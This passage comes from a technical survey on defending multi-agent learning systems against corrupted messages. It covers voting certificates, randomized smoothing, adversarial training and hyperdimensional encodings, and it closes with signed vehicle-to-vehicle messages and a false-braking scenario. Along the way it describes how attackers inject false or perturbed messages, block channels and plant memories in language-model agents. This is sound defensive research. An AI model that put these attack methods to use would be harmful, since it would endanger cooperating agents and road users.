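where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates. In a test with two compromised senders and six honest ones, averaged over twenty games, the compromised senders had larger values of β than the honest ones.

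With 30 agents and three corrupted messages, removing one false message would raise the largest usable k from 5 to 8. The proof still applies if the removed message was false, but a large β does not guarantee that it was. An honest sender with unique information can also have a large β, because its message is supposed to change what the receiver does. If the receiver removes that message and still raises k to 8, three of the remaining 28 messages are false. Only about 35 percent of the subsets are then clean, and the guarantee for continuous actions no longer holds.

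## What a certificate covers, and other ways to obtain one

For discrete actions, the ensemble's certificate can cover a bad action if a single clean subset also leads to it. With nine agents, two corrupted messages and k = 2, 15 message pairs are clean and 13 are tainted. If the policy chooses badly on 2 percent of clean pairs, independently for each pair, at least one of the 15 leads to a bad action on about 26 percent of steps. An attacker who can predict that action and controls the tainted pairs can get it certified.

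A receiver could raise the threshold to 21 of the 28 votes. Any winner would then have the support of at least eight of the 15 clean pairs, which is a majority. But the clean pairs can supply only 15 votes, so reaching 21 would also require at least six tainted pairs to agree, and the attacker could always prevent that.

The certificate also depends on the assumed limit C. A receiver that allows for two false messages requires 14 votes. If three messages are false, there are 18 tainted pairs, so false messages can supply all 14 votes. The check still passes, and the receiver gets no warning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticizes classical fault-tolerance guarantees for assuming a fixed, known number of compromised agents. In a team of language-model agents, that number can grow as one infected agent compromises others.

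A shared fault can exceed the limit without any attacker. If five of eight teammates run the same faulty software and report the same wrong position, only three of the 28 pairs contain no faulty message. Because the faulty messages agree, the vote may look unusually decisive. Sun and colleagues assume that hardware faults stay within the limit, which is reasonable for independent failures but not for a defect in a part that every robot uses.

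For discrete actions, a designer cannot guarantee the limit on lost return in advance, because the receiver learns only during play whether every step has enough votes. The certificate also does not cover a compromised agent's physical actions. These cannot harm the receiver in FoodCollector or InventoryManager, but on a road, a compromised car could brake sharply in front of the receiver, and voting over messages would not protect it.

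### Memory and teammates

The proof for a single action compares subsets while holding the receiver's own history τ fixed, so τ must not contain corrupted messages. A recurrent policy that stores messages in its memory would break this assumption, because a false message from an earlier step could influence the action chosen from every subset, including subsets with no corrupted current messages.

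The list of eight stored messages in FoodCollector causes a similar problem. An attacker that could insert messages on two different channels at each step might fill the list in four steps, unless honest senders replaced the false entries in time. The limit C therefore has to apply to the whole list, not just to the messages that arrive in one step.

Sun and colleagues prove their guarantees about return for one receiver at a time, with its teammates' policies fixed. For discrete actions, the argument should extend to a team in which every agent uses the ensemble and has a certificate at every step, because the team could then have taken the same joint actions without an attack. The argument does not cover cases where the attacker also misleads undefended teammates.

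### Voting over a few random subsets

Sun and colleagues also describe a cheaper variant. At each step, the receiver draws D different subsets at random and votes over only those. Let n be the number of all subsets and c the number of clean ones. For continuous actions, the median is guaranteed to stay within the clean range if more than half the drawn subsets are clean. The probability of this is

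p = Σ binom(c, j) · binom(n−c, D−j) / binom(n, D), summed over every j greater than D/2.

With 15 clean pairs out of 28 and D = 5, the receiver needs at least three clean pairs:

p = (455 · 78 + 1,365 · 13 + 3,003) / 98,280 = 56,238 / 98,280 ≈ 0.57.

This is the lower bound in the paper's theorem. If the receiver draws again at each step, the probability of a clean majority on ten steps in a row is about 0.4 percent, and over a 200-step game it is practically zero. Increasing D raises the per-step probability slowly, to 0.66 for D = 15 and 0.86 for D = 25.

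In discrete FoodCollector with two corrupted messages, reward fell as D fell, but the receiver kept some protection even at D = 1, the single random pair mentioned earlier. This is consistent with the weak bound because many pairs with a corrupted message still lead to reasonable actions, and one bad move rarely ruins a game.

The variant makes more sense for a large team with few corrupted messages. With 30 agents, three corrupted messages and k = 2, 325 of the 406 pairs are clean. A random draw of 25 pairs has a clean majority with a probability above 0.999, and all 200 draws in a game have a clean majority about 96 percent of the time. The attacker must not be able to predict the draws, or it could use them to choose which channels to corrupt.

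For discrete actions, the theorem's probability depends on the number of votes for the winner. If all five drawn pairs agree, the winner lacks clean support only when all five are tainted, which happens in 1.3 percent of draws. Entirely tainted draws can still make up a larger share of unanimous votes, so a unanimous vote does not warrant 98.7 percent confidence. For example, if clean pairs rarely agree with each other and the attacker makes all the tainted ones agree, most unanimous votes will come from entirely tainted draws.

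*SMSR* (2026) applies a similar vote to a language-model agent whose stored memories may include planted ones. The system runs the model several times on random selections of memories, has a judge label each answer, and takes the majority label. It votes on labels because attackers can exploit a vote based on exact wording.

### Adding noise to observations

Randomized smoothing protects against a different attacker, who can alter every input but only slightly. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) uses it to defend against small changes in every agent's observation. This defense would cover messages only if they were part of that observation and the changes to them were just as small.

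At each step, the method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the observations, records the action each agent would choose, and repeats this 10,000 times. Each agent then takes its most frequent action. The certificate guarantees that this action stays the same if the agent's observation moves by a straight-line distance of at most

d = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most frequent action, p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, with σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, d is about 0.13. The guarantee holds because a small shift in the observation shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same small amount, and the old and new distributions overlap too much for the runner-up to become the most frequent action.

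Both probabilities are estimated from samples, so each certificate can be wrong with a small probability, which Mu and colleagues set to 1 percent for teams. Four agents acting for 50 steps need 200 certificates, of which up to two could be wrong on average. Mu and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false certificates among those it grants, but not the chance that at least one is false.

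The method also multiplies each agent's p-value, the figure the procedure tests, by a measure of how much the agent's action matters to the team, so unimportant agents pass more easily. The standard proof of the procedure assumes unmodified p-values, so it does not automatically cover this step. The smallest d among the agents that pass becomes the limit for the team.

Mu and colleagues bound the whole return by searching a tree of possible games. When an agent's most frequent action isn't certain enough, the search also follows the second most frequent. The guaranteed return is the lowest total reward on any branch.

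The experiments used two-agent teams in a game called Checkers. With σ = 0.1, the limit d was 0.031 for a team trained with VDN, which treats the team's value as the sum of the agents' values, and 0.038 for one trained with QMIX. The guaranteed rewards were 79.84 for VDN and 19.96 for QMIX. The teams earned exactly these rewards under a gradient-based attack, so the bounds are tight. The QMIX team tolerated larger changes but earned only a quarter as much. In a game with four agents, QMIX had a guaranteed reward of −20, so even a precise certificate does not mean that a team performs well.

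These limits are small. Switching one number in a FoodCollector message from 1 to −1 changes it by 2, which is more than 50 times the larger of the two Checkers limits.

Newer work mostly extends smoothing for single agents. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains a policy to maximize the change it can tolerate before its expected return may fall below a target. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) puts a lower bound on a measure of return that gives bad outcomes extra weight. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to reports between language-model agents. Its guarantee is probabilistic and again requires the changes to be small.

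### Bounding the value of each action

*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* assumes that an attacker can alter every message at every step, but can change each number in a message by at most ε. Its method, CroMAC, uses interval bound propagation to bound how much such changes can alter a network's output. If a layer computes Wm + b, changing each input by up to ε changes the output by at most |W|ε. With weights of 2 and −1 and ε = 0.1, the output can change by up to 0.3.

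Repeating this for each layer gives the lowest and highest value the network can assign to each action. If going left is worth at least 4.0 and every other action at most 3.5, no permitted change can alter the choice.

The difficulty in CroMAC is connecting the messages to the bounds on action values. CroMAC turns each message into a normal distribution and combines the distributions, giving more weight to those with less variance. During training, a separate network encodes the true state, and the bounds cover changes of up to κε in that encoding. Training then pushes the combined distribution toward the encoded state.

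There is no proof that changing the messages by ε moves their combination by at most κε. The paper chooses κ by experiment, and 3 worked best in Hallway. Its bound for the combining step also includes differences between the messages, which remain even when ε is zero, so the bound can't be reduced to a fixed multiple of ε. The action values can also be wrong without any attack, because they are only the network's estimates of future return.

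The paper compares CroMAC with the ensemble on several tasks. The table gives win rates for three of them.

| Task and method | No attack | Attack used in training | Largest change tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, CroMAC | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Hallway, ensemble | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Foraging, CroMAC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Foraging, ensemble | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| StarCraft, CroMAC | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
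| StarCraft, ensemble | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

CroMAC generally did better under attack, but these results don't test the ensemble's guarantee, because the attacker altered every message. This version of Hallway has three agents, so each receives two messages, and the guarantee doesn't hold if either is false. CroMAC's robustness depends heavily on the attack, as the later tests by Song and colleagues showed when its performance collapsed.

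### Verifying a simpler copy of the policy

A model checker is a program that works through every state a model of a system can reach. Neural networks are hard to check this way, so Farooq and Iqbal (2026) train a decision tree to copy each agent's network and check the trees instead (*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*).

The main test used five simulated drones that had to capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each message was one of 128 codes. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 percent of test cases. The team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The probability of a collision in a 200-step game was 0.3 percent, below the limit of 1 percent.

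The model checker examines two drones at a time, and the method adds up the collision probabilities for all the pairs. If the figure for each pair is right, the sum cannot be lower than the true probability of at least one collision. But the checker has to use 1,000 simulated games to estimate how the other drones behave. For seven drones, the sum was 0.41 percent. Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case estimation error at 1.68 percentage points and say this still leaves the total well below 1 percent, but adding the error to the sum gives about 2.1 percent.

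Applying the result to the original networks adds more uncertainty because the trees and networks disagree on 2.1 percent of decisions. In the worst case, this adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the bound on the collision probability, which makes the bound useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. In 10,000 simulated games, the original networks had a collision rate of 0.2 percent. This is good evidence of safety under the tested conditions, but Farooq and Iqbal do not claim a provable upper limit.

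Their model also has no attacker, so every message comes from an honest drone. Since there are only 128 possible messages, a designer could add a compromised drone that may send any of them and let the model checker search for the worst sequence of messages. Continuous messages would make this search harder, and they also made the copies less accurate, with agreement falling to 86.3 percent for TarMAC.

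*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) verifies several neural agents, including agents with memory, without the copying step. Its method can check properties over unlimited time, but only if piecewise-linear constraints can describe the whole system.

### What each method proves

The table also includes Lee and Panagou's guarantee for messages exchanged during training, which holds even if the communication network changes over time.

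| Method | What it proves | Against whom | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, discrete actions | A clean subset led to the action, if the winner has enough votes | Up to C messages replaced with anything | 28 network runs per step for nine agents and k = 2 |
| Ensemble, continuous actions | Each coordinate of the action is within the clean range | The same, if most subsets are clean | The same, with a limit on k |
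| D random subsets | The same as the full ensemble, but only with some probability at each step | The same, if the attacker cannot predict the draw | D network runs per step |
| Randomized smoothing | Certified agents keep their actions, and the return has a lower bound, both with statistical error | Small changes to every observation | 10,000 noisy samples per step and a tree search |
| CroMAC | Limits on estimated action values when the state encoding changes; the link to messages is learned | Small changes to every message | Access to the true state in training, and tuning of κ |
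| Decision trees | Probabilities of safe behavior in an approximate model | No attacker | 52 minutes of checking for five agents, almost four hours for seven |
| Comparing copies in training | Linear critics reach the same limit as without an attack | Up to F altered transmissions per step between honest agents | A dense network and more traffic |

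## Training senders and receivers against corrupted messages

In adversarial training, agents train on corrupted messages and then act with an ordinary policy that needs no filter or vote. The ablated message ensemble, by contrast, trains without an attacker and relies on its vote for protection. Adversarial training works very well against small changes to messages, but it is much less reliable when a false message may contain anything, because the agents can train on only a few of the possible attacks.

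### Attack and defense as one problem

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem. Let θ be the parameters of the agents' networks and δ the change an attacker adds to a message. Training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, δ) ],

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the agents do their task, and E is the average over training examples. The inner part finds the most harmful permitted change to the current networks, and the outer part adjusts the networks to reduce the harm.

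In principle, the attacker should search again after every adjustment to the team. For a single decision, a few gradient steps approximate that search fairly well, so a designer can recompute the attack for each training example. In reinforcement learning, a false message also affects later steps, so the attacker is usually a trained policy too. Designers alternate between training the attacker against a frozen team and training the team against a frozen attacker. If each phase is long, the team can overfit to the current attacker, so R-MACRL keeps a population of attackers and filters.

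The parameters θ can belong to the sender's encoder, the receiver's policy or both. Training the encoder can make the system look more robust than it is. If the encoder learns to double every number it sends, a change of at most ε matters half as much, but a real attacker could double its changes too. A designer can prevent this by fixing the scale of the messages.

### Small changes to shared features

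In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this approach on messages. They simulated vehicles that share data from their laser scanners. Each vehicle's network turns its scan into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes the surroundings from above, and sends the map to the others. The receiver combines all the maps and draws a box around each object it detects.

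The attacker could change each number in one vehicle's map by at most 0.1. It knew the receiver's network and took one gradient step per frame, starting from the previous frame's change. The table gives average precision, a detection score out of 100.

| Vehicles, including the receiver | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| One attacker | 7.6 | 52.3 | 76.2 |
| No attack, median in the network | 82.1 | 87.1 | 90.8 |
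| One attacker, median in the network | 12.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 |

Random changes of the same size as the attacker's had no effect. Honest senders dilute the attack, as they do in any average. More attackers strengthen it, especially if they coordinate. With two attackers among four vehicles, the score fell to 39.0 when each planned its change alone and to 28.3 when they planned together.

An attacker without access to the receiver's network was much less effective. Using a substitute network it had trained itself, it lowered the two-vehicle score only from 82.2 to 81.3, because separately trained networks encode the same scene differently. When it could intercept real messages and train the substitute to imitate them, it lowered the score to 72.5.

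Tu and colleagues then trained the vehicles' networks on attacked messages, computing a new δ for every example. They did this for teams of four with different numbers of coordinated attackers.

| Attackers during training | No attacker in test | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.5 |

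Training against one attacker removed almost all the damage that one attacker could do and slightly improved performance without attackers. It protected less well against two or three attackers. Training against three attackers protected against one, two or three attackers and lowered the score without attackers by only 0.4.

In the last result in the table, three of the four vehicles were attackers, so every message the receiver got was corrupted. It still scored 88.5, well above the 82.2 that two honest vehicles achieved together, so it must have been using information from the altered maps. This was possible because a change of 0.1 leaves most of a map's content intact, which would not be true if the attacker could replace the whole map. The attack also took only one gradient step per frame, so an attacker with more time to optimize against the trained networks would be a harder test.

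### Penalizing sensitivity to small changes

A designer can also make the receiver less sensitive to its messages directly, by adding a smoothness penalty to the ordinary loss:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( π(· | τ, m+δ), π(· | τ, m) ) ].

Here π(· | τ, m) gives the probabilities of the receiver's actions when its own history is τ and its messages are m. D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the receiver estimates the value of each action instead, D can be the largest change in any of those values. The penalty depends only on how much a small change to the messages can alter the decision, not on the attacker's goal.

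Suppose a message is a single number m, and the receiver goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sm)) and left otherwise. A larger s makes the receiver more sensitive to changes in the message. If the honest message is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the attacker can change it to −0.1. With s = 20, the probability of going right falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and the penalty before weighting is 1.52. With s = 2, the probability falls only from 0.55 to 0.45, and the penalty is 0.02.

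But if the attacker may change the message from 1 to −1, the receiver with s = 2 also goes from 0.88 to 0.12. The penalty never compares these two messages, because they are ten times ε apart. It shouldn't compare them, since an honest 1 and an honest −1 mean different things, and a receiver that reacted the same way to both would gain nothing from the message. A smoothness penalty therefore gives no protection against unbounded corruption. In this example, the smoother receiver also makes little use of an honest but weak signal such as 0.1, which may be a drawback.

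ERNIE, a method by Bukharin and colleagues, applies a penalty of this form to observations. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested ERNIE on six StarCraft maps where agents see nearby teammates but send no messages. At each step, a gradient-based attack changed every number in one agent's observation by 0.1. The average win rate was about 74 percent without a defense, 85 percent with ERNIE, and 97 percent for a team trained on this attack. When there was no attack, ERNIE did not lower the average win rate.

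### When the attacker can send anything

Adversarial training brought no overall benefit in tests by Sun and colleagues, who suspect that the false messages were too varied for the receiver to adapt. This is plausible under their threat model, because an attacker who can falsify two of eight messages can choose any of 28 pairs of channels and give each message any value in its range. In their example, an agent moves toward the average of the coordinates it receives, and an attacker learns to shift that average by sending extreme coordinates. Training against this attacker would teach the agent to discount extreme coordinates but give it no practice with false coordinates in the normal range. Small attacks, by contrast, all lie close to the honest message, so practice on some of them helps against the rest.

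The result also suggests that training did not fully solve the min-max problem. A receiver can always ignore its messages, so the exact solution's worst case must be at least as good as the best policy without messages. Sun and colleagues' receiver sometimes did worse than agents trained without communication, so it had not learned to resist the attack or to ignore its messages.

### A diverse population of attackers

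One remedy is to train against many different attackers, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) do with MA3C in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*. They assume that an attacker can alter every message at once, but they limit the total change to each message because they consider it almost impossible to defend against unlimited changes to all messages.

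A team of N agents has N(N−1) channels, too many for one attacking network to handle easily. MA3C therefore assigns a small attacker to each sender. It sees what that sender sees and alters the N−1 messages the sender transmits. These small attackers learn together, with the negative of the team's reward as their shared reward, and count as one attacker in the population. The population holds 20 such attackers and changes as follows:

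1. MA3C picks a quarter of the attackers at random and trains each of them further against the current team.
2. It records ten games played under each new attacker. A network summarizes how the team behaved in those games as a vector.
3. If the new vector is far enough from every other vector in the population, the new attacker replaces the oldest one. Otherwise, it competes with the most similar attacker, and the stronger of the two stays.

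The rule compares attackers by their effect on the team, because two attacks can use different numbers and still cause the same mistake. In the StarCraft battle where an Overseer guides two Roaches, some attackers in the population sent the Roaches to a false location, while others made one Roach wander off or kept the Roaches from fighting.

The team then trains again, facing one randomly chosen attacker in each game. In the Overseer battle, the two phases alternated 15 times. In each cycle, the team learned from 205,000 steps of experience and the attackers from about 500,000. Because the attacker is chosen at random, MA3C improves the team's average result against the population rather than its worst result.

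Yuan and colleagues tested MA3C on agents that broadcast their observations. Besides the Overseer battle, the tasks included Hallway, in which agents in separate corridors must reach the goal at the same moment, and Gold Panner, in which one agent sees the gold and must call two others to help lift it. The table shows success rates without an attack, then against attackers the agents had not met in training.

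| Training or defense | Hallway, three corridors | Overseer battle | Gold Panner, four regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, then 0.00 | 0.81, then 0.26 | 0.88, then 0.38 |
| Random noise | 0.99, then 0.13 | 0.88, then 0.51 | 0.88, then 0.41 |
| One attacker and its earlier versions | 0.67, then 0.88 | 0.84, then 0.28 | 0.86, then 0.81 |
| Population without the diversity rule | 0.66, then 0.96 | 0.86, then 0.54 | 0.86, then 0.68 |
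| MA3C | 0.97, then 0.98 | 0.86, then 0.67 | 0.87, then 0.81 |
| Ablated message ensemble | 0.98, then 0.00 | 0.81, then 0.39 | 0.23, then 0.10 |

MA3C had the best or joint best result under attack on all three tasks, and lost little or no performance when messages were clean. Training against diverse attackers helped most in the Overseer battle. In Gold Panner, training against a single attacker worked just as well and took 30 hours instead of 123. Training without any attacker took nine hours.

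The Hallway results show a different risk, which is that teams may come to depend on the attack. Two of the methods did much better under attack than without one, and their results without an attack varied enormously between runs. Some of these teams had apparently learned to rely on the altered messages and failed when messages arrived unaltered. Training with some attack-free games would be an obvious precaution.

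These tests probably favor MA3C. The same method generated both the unfamiliar attackers and the training population, and the score is an average over 20 unfamiliar attackers, some taken from early in their own training. When Yuan and colleagues allowed larger changes than in training, every method did worse, but MA3C still did best.

The comparison with the ensemble is also uneven, because the attack altered every message. Yuan and colleagues repeated it with only some channels under attack, and MA3C still scored higher, 0.81 to 0.60 in the Overseer battle. But each agent there receives only two messages, so a single false one voids the ensemble's guarantee. The ensemble's result without attacks in Gold Panner is fairer evidence against it. Only one agent knows where the gold is, and a vote over subsets of messages can easily lose that information.

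### Removing the most important channels

Some teams are fragile because they rely on a few channels. In T2MAC, agents learn when to communicate and with whom. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 percent of the channels in a T2MAC team carried nearly 70 percent of the communication. The paper's method, DMAC, trains an attacker to find and block the most important channels, then retrains the team under this attack.

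The attacker has one decision-maker for each pair of agents, so a team of nine has 36. At every step, each of them either leaves its channel open or blocks it in both directions. Their shared reward is

1 / ( Σ γᵗ (w₁rₜ + w₂bₜ) + ξ ),

where rₜ is the team's reward, bₜ is the number of blocked channels, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and ξ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The attacker earns more when the team does badly, but also when it blocks fewer channels. Without the second incentive, it could simply block everything, and the team would learn nothing about which channels it relied on too heavily.

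Ma and colleagues tested teams of seven to ten agents on four tasks. A learned attack altered the content of messages to reduce the receiver's reward. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Team | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic junction | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, no attack | 81.2 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 88.6 |
| T2MAC with DMAC, no attack | 83.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 90.7 |
| T2MAC, attacked | 27.8 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
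| T2MAC with DMAC, attacked | 60.4 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 66.3 |
| I2C, no attack | 76.9 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 82.4 |
| I2C with DMAC, no attack | 79.4 | 83.6 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| I2C, attacked | 22.4 | 24.3 | 37.7 | 32.5 |
| I2C with DMAC, attacked | 58.3 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 62.5 |

DMAC recovered more than half the lost success rate on every task. The ensemble and R-MACRL helped much less. Under the same attack, T2MAC teams with the ensemble succeeded in 38 to 51 percent of games, and those with R-MACRL in 33 to 47 percent. When the attacker sent random messages instead, T2MAC teams with DMAC succeeded in 70 to 74 percent of games.

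Training with missing messages is surprisingly helpful against false ones, which are harder to notice because they look like any other message. It probably helps because DMAC spreads communication more evenly, so each channel has less influence. In StarCraft, the standard deviation of T2MAC's channel use fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while average use barely changed. A more even network offers less protection against an attacker who controls many channels at once.

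DMAC also improved clean performance on every task, by 2 to 6 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that the original teams had converged on a poor communication pattern and that blocking channels made them explore others. But the retrained teams also had more training. Retraining for the same time without blocking channels would separate the two effects.

### Cutting the team in two

Lee and colleagues' interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL) blocks information between whole groups of agents. It works on observations and actions, not messages, but is relevant here because seeing a teammate and receiving a message from it serve much the same purpose, and an agent can lose either.

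At the start of each game, IBAL splits the team at random into two groups. It then attacks the connection between them in two ways:

- *Observations*: IBAL estimates the mutual information between each number an agent observes and the other group's actions, which is a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It sets the most revealing numbers to zero. In practice, this hides the other group.
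- *Actions*: with a certain probability, IBAL replaces an agent's action with the one least related to what the other group is doing. In StarCraft, this often means retreating. The highest probability it may use rises by 10 percent whenever the team wins at least 80 percent of its games.

Lee and colleagues prove that a team under a given attack of this kind faces the same problem as an unattacked team in an altered environment. Ordinary learning algorithms can therefore train the team. The proof doesn't bound how much an attack can reduce the return, so it isn't a robustness certificate.

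The next table shows the published win rates, averaged over the six StarCraft maps. The last column shows results from a test without an attacker, in which one randomly chosen teammate is disabled.

| Training | No attack | Interaction-breaking attack | One teammate missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.2 | 5.9 | 25.1 |
| Smoothness penalty (ERNIE) | 97.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Small gradient-based changes | 97.4 | 9.2 | 32.7 |
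| One learned attacker on observations | 96.5 | 11.1 | 27.3 |
| IBAL | 99.3 | 86.2 | 79.8 |

IBAL has an advantage in the second column because it trained on the same kind of attack. The test with a missing teammate is better evidence, since none of the methods had trained for it. Performance without an attack did not suffer either. The other methods' low scores confirm that robustness to small changes does not carry over to large ones. A team trained on gradient-based changes of 0.1 won 97 percent of games under that attack but only 9 percent when information about its teammates disappeared.

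Lee and colleagues also tried changing the most revealing numbers during training instead of setting them to zero. On a map with eight marines, the win rate was 88.4 percent with zeros, 78.1 percent with random noise and 38.5 percent with gradient-based changes. They suggest that altered numbers still leak some information about the other group, so the agents never have to learn to manage without it. IBAL teaches agents to act when information is missing but gives them no practice with convincing false reports.

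### Messages that are hard to distort

A designer can also build robustness into the messages themselves. One approach uses the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory. It trains the encoder to maximize

I(M; A) − β I(M; O),

where I is mutual information, M is the message, O is what the sender observes, and A is the decision the message should support. The first term rewards useful content. The second penalizes everything else the message reveals about the observation, with a weight of β. An encoder trained this way should drop irrelevant details, leaving fewer places where noise can affect the decision. The MAGI method of Ding and colleagues applies the principle to the whole network of communicating agents. But the principle does not help a receiver recognize a false message, and a compromised sender can produce a short, relevant and false one.

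The hyperdimensional symbolic messages of Song and colleagues rely on redundancy instead. Their system, Herm, builds each message from random vectors, typically with no more than 256 numbers each, using two operations. Binding, written ⊗, joins two vectors into one that resembles neither. Bundling, written ⊕, adds vectors into one that resembles all of them. A message about an enemy at x = 3 with a health of 40 is

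enemy ⊗ [ (x ⊗ 3) ⊕ (health ⊗ 40) ].

To read the enemy's x-coordinate, a person or program reverses the binding with "enemy" and then with "x", and finds the value whose vector is most similar to the result. This works only if the vectors are long enough. Two unrelated random vectors of d numbers each typically have a similarity of about 1/√d, on a scale where identical vectors score 1. That is 0.06 for d = 256 but 0.18 for d = 32, and Herm performed poorly with only 32.

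Neighboring values need similar vectors so that a little noise causes only a small error. Herm creates one random vector for the lowest value of an attribute and another for the highest. For a value 30 percent of the way up, it takes the lowest value's vector and replaces the first 30 percent of its numbers with the corresponding numbers from the highest value's vector.

Song and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well messages preserve the similarities between observations, where 1 is a perfect score. In a foraging game on a 9-by-9 grid, Herm's messages scored 0.88 without noise and 0.62 under the strongest random noise, while ordinary neural messages scored 0.86 and 0.44.

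When messages were not corrupted, Herm performed at least as well as the comparison systems. One of these combined MAIC, an ordinary communication method, with the ablated message ensemble. The table compares this system's win rates with Herm's on two StarCraft maps under the strongest gradient-based attacks tested.

| Map and method | No attack | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five marines, Herm | 67.2 | 18.6 | 33.9 |
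| Five marines, MAIC with ensemble | 48.9 | 15.1 | 36.0 |
| Five Zealots against an Ultralisk, Herm | 79.0 | 25.1 | 58.5 |
| Five Zealots against an Ultralisk, MAIC with ensemble | 77.8 | 6.2 | 37.5 |

Herm usually did better, but with five marines it did slightly worse under the five-step attack. That attack did less harm than the one with fewer steps, although more steps should normally do more harm. It had to keep the whole message within a fixed straight-line distance of the original, which probably made it the weaker attack.

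Song and colleagues point out that Herm has only one small trained network between the combined messages and the receiver's decision process, so an attacker can easily calculate which changes to a message would do the most harm. Herm also fixes its encoding before training, so the sender cannot learn a code that resists these changes. They propose training the encoding and the policy together in future work.

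## Signed messages and misbehavior detection in vehicle networks

Cars that exchange messages by radio face the same problem as the agents in FoodCollector, except that their messages have standard formats with readable fields, and the sender signs each one. Engineers call this exchange vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, because roadside equipment takes part too. A valid signature shows that a certified device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the content is true. The receiver therefore also needs misbehavior detection, which flags correctly signed messages whose content is implausible or false.

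*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes the main European message types. Each car regularly broadcasts a cooperative awareness message (CAM) with its position, speed and heading. A decentralized environmental notification message (DENM) reports an event such as an accident or emergency braking. Cars can also send lists of the objects their sensors have detected. North American cars use a basic safety message instead of the CAM.

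### How a car signs a message

A car first registers with an authority under its long-term identity, then receives short-lived certificates, known as authorization tickets in Europe and pseudonym certificates in the United States. Each certificate contains a public key and a list of the message types its holder may send, but nothing that identifies the car or its owner. The car switches between certificates so that someone who records its messages cannot easily track it.

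A signed message then works like this:

1. The sender combines the content with the current time and a code for the application, and signs the result with the private key that belongs to its current certificate.
2. It attaches the certificate, or a short digest that identifies it.
3. The receiver checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one bit.
4. The receiver checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate, that the certificate is still valid and covers this kind of message, and that the message is recent. The last check stops an attacker from replaying old messages.
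5. The receiver makes sure that the certificate is not on a list of revoked ones.

The message format comes from the IEEE 1609.2 standard, whose current edition (IEEE, 2022) replaced one from 2016. A companion standard also in force, IEEE's *Wireless Access in Vehicular Environments (WAVE)* (2022), covers how devices obtain and manage their certificates. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has its own security specifications, but they use the IEEE data structures.

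### A braking event that never happened

Suppose a certified car is driving on a highway at a steady 100 kilometers per hour and sends a DENM announcing that it is braking hard. The message passes every check in the list above because its signature is valid, its certificate is current and allows emergency-braking warnings, and it is a few milliseconds old. A car behind may brake for no reason, and the next one may run into it.

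ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) defines a misbehaving entity as a station that sends false or misleading messages using valid certificates, whether it is an attacker or has a broken sensor. This is the compromised sender in the earlier threat models.

Gaber and colleagues simulated what such senders can do to traffic. They ran 1,870 cars, including 374 attackers, on a road network for an hour and let 150 honest cars adjust their speed in response to messages. They turned message signing off, but this makes little difference to most of the attacks because the attackers are ordinary participants who could have signed their messages. The table shows results for some of the attacks. The last column counts collisions in which at least one car was acting on a false message.

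| Attack | Collisions | Car acting on a false message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| False speed | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and ghost cars | 76 | 7 |
| Too many messages | 65 | 0 |
| False braking and intersection warnings | 60 | 1 |
| All attack types mixed | 66 | 7 |

Each row comes from a single run, so differences of about ten in either direction could easily be chance. The increase for false speeds is less likely to be chance, and part of its cause is visible in the logs. In one case, a stationary attacker reported a speed of 46.19 meters per second. The car behind therefore set its target speed to 18 meters per second, accelerated, and hit the attacker two seconds later. The simulator's safe-distance check was off while messages controlled a car's speed. A real car with working radar would probably have stopped, so these numbers show the effect of relying on messages alone.

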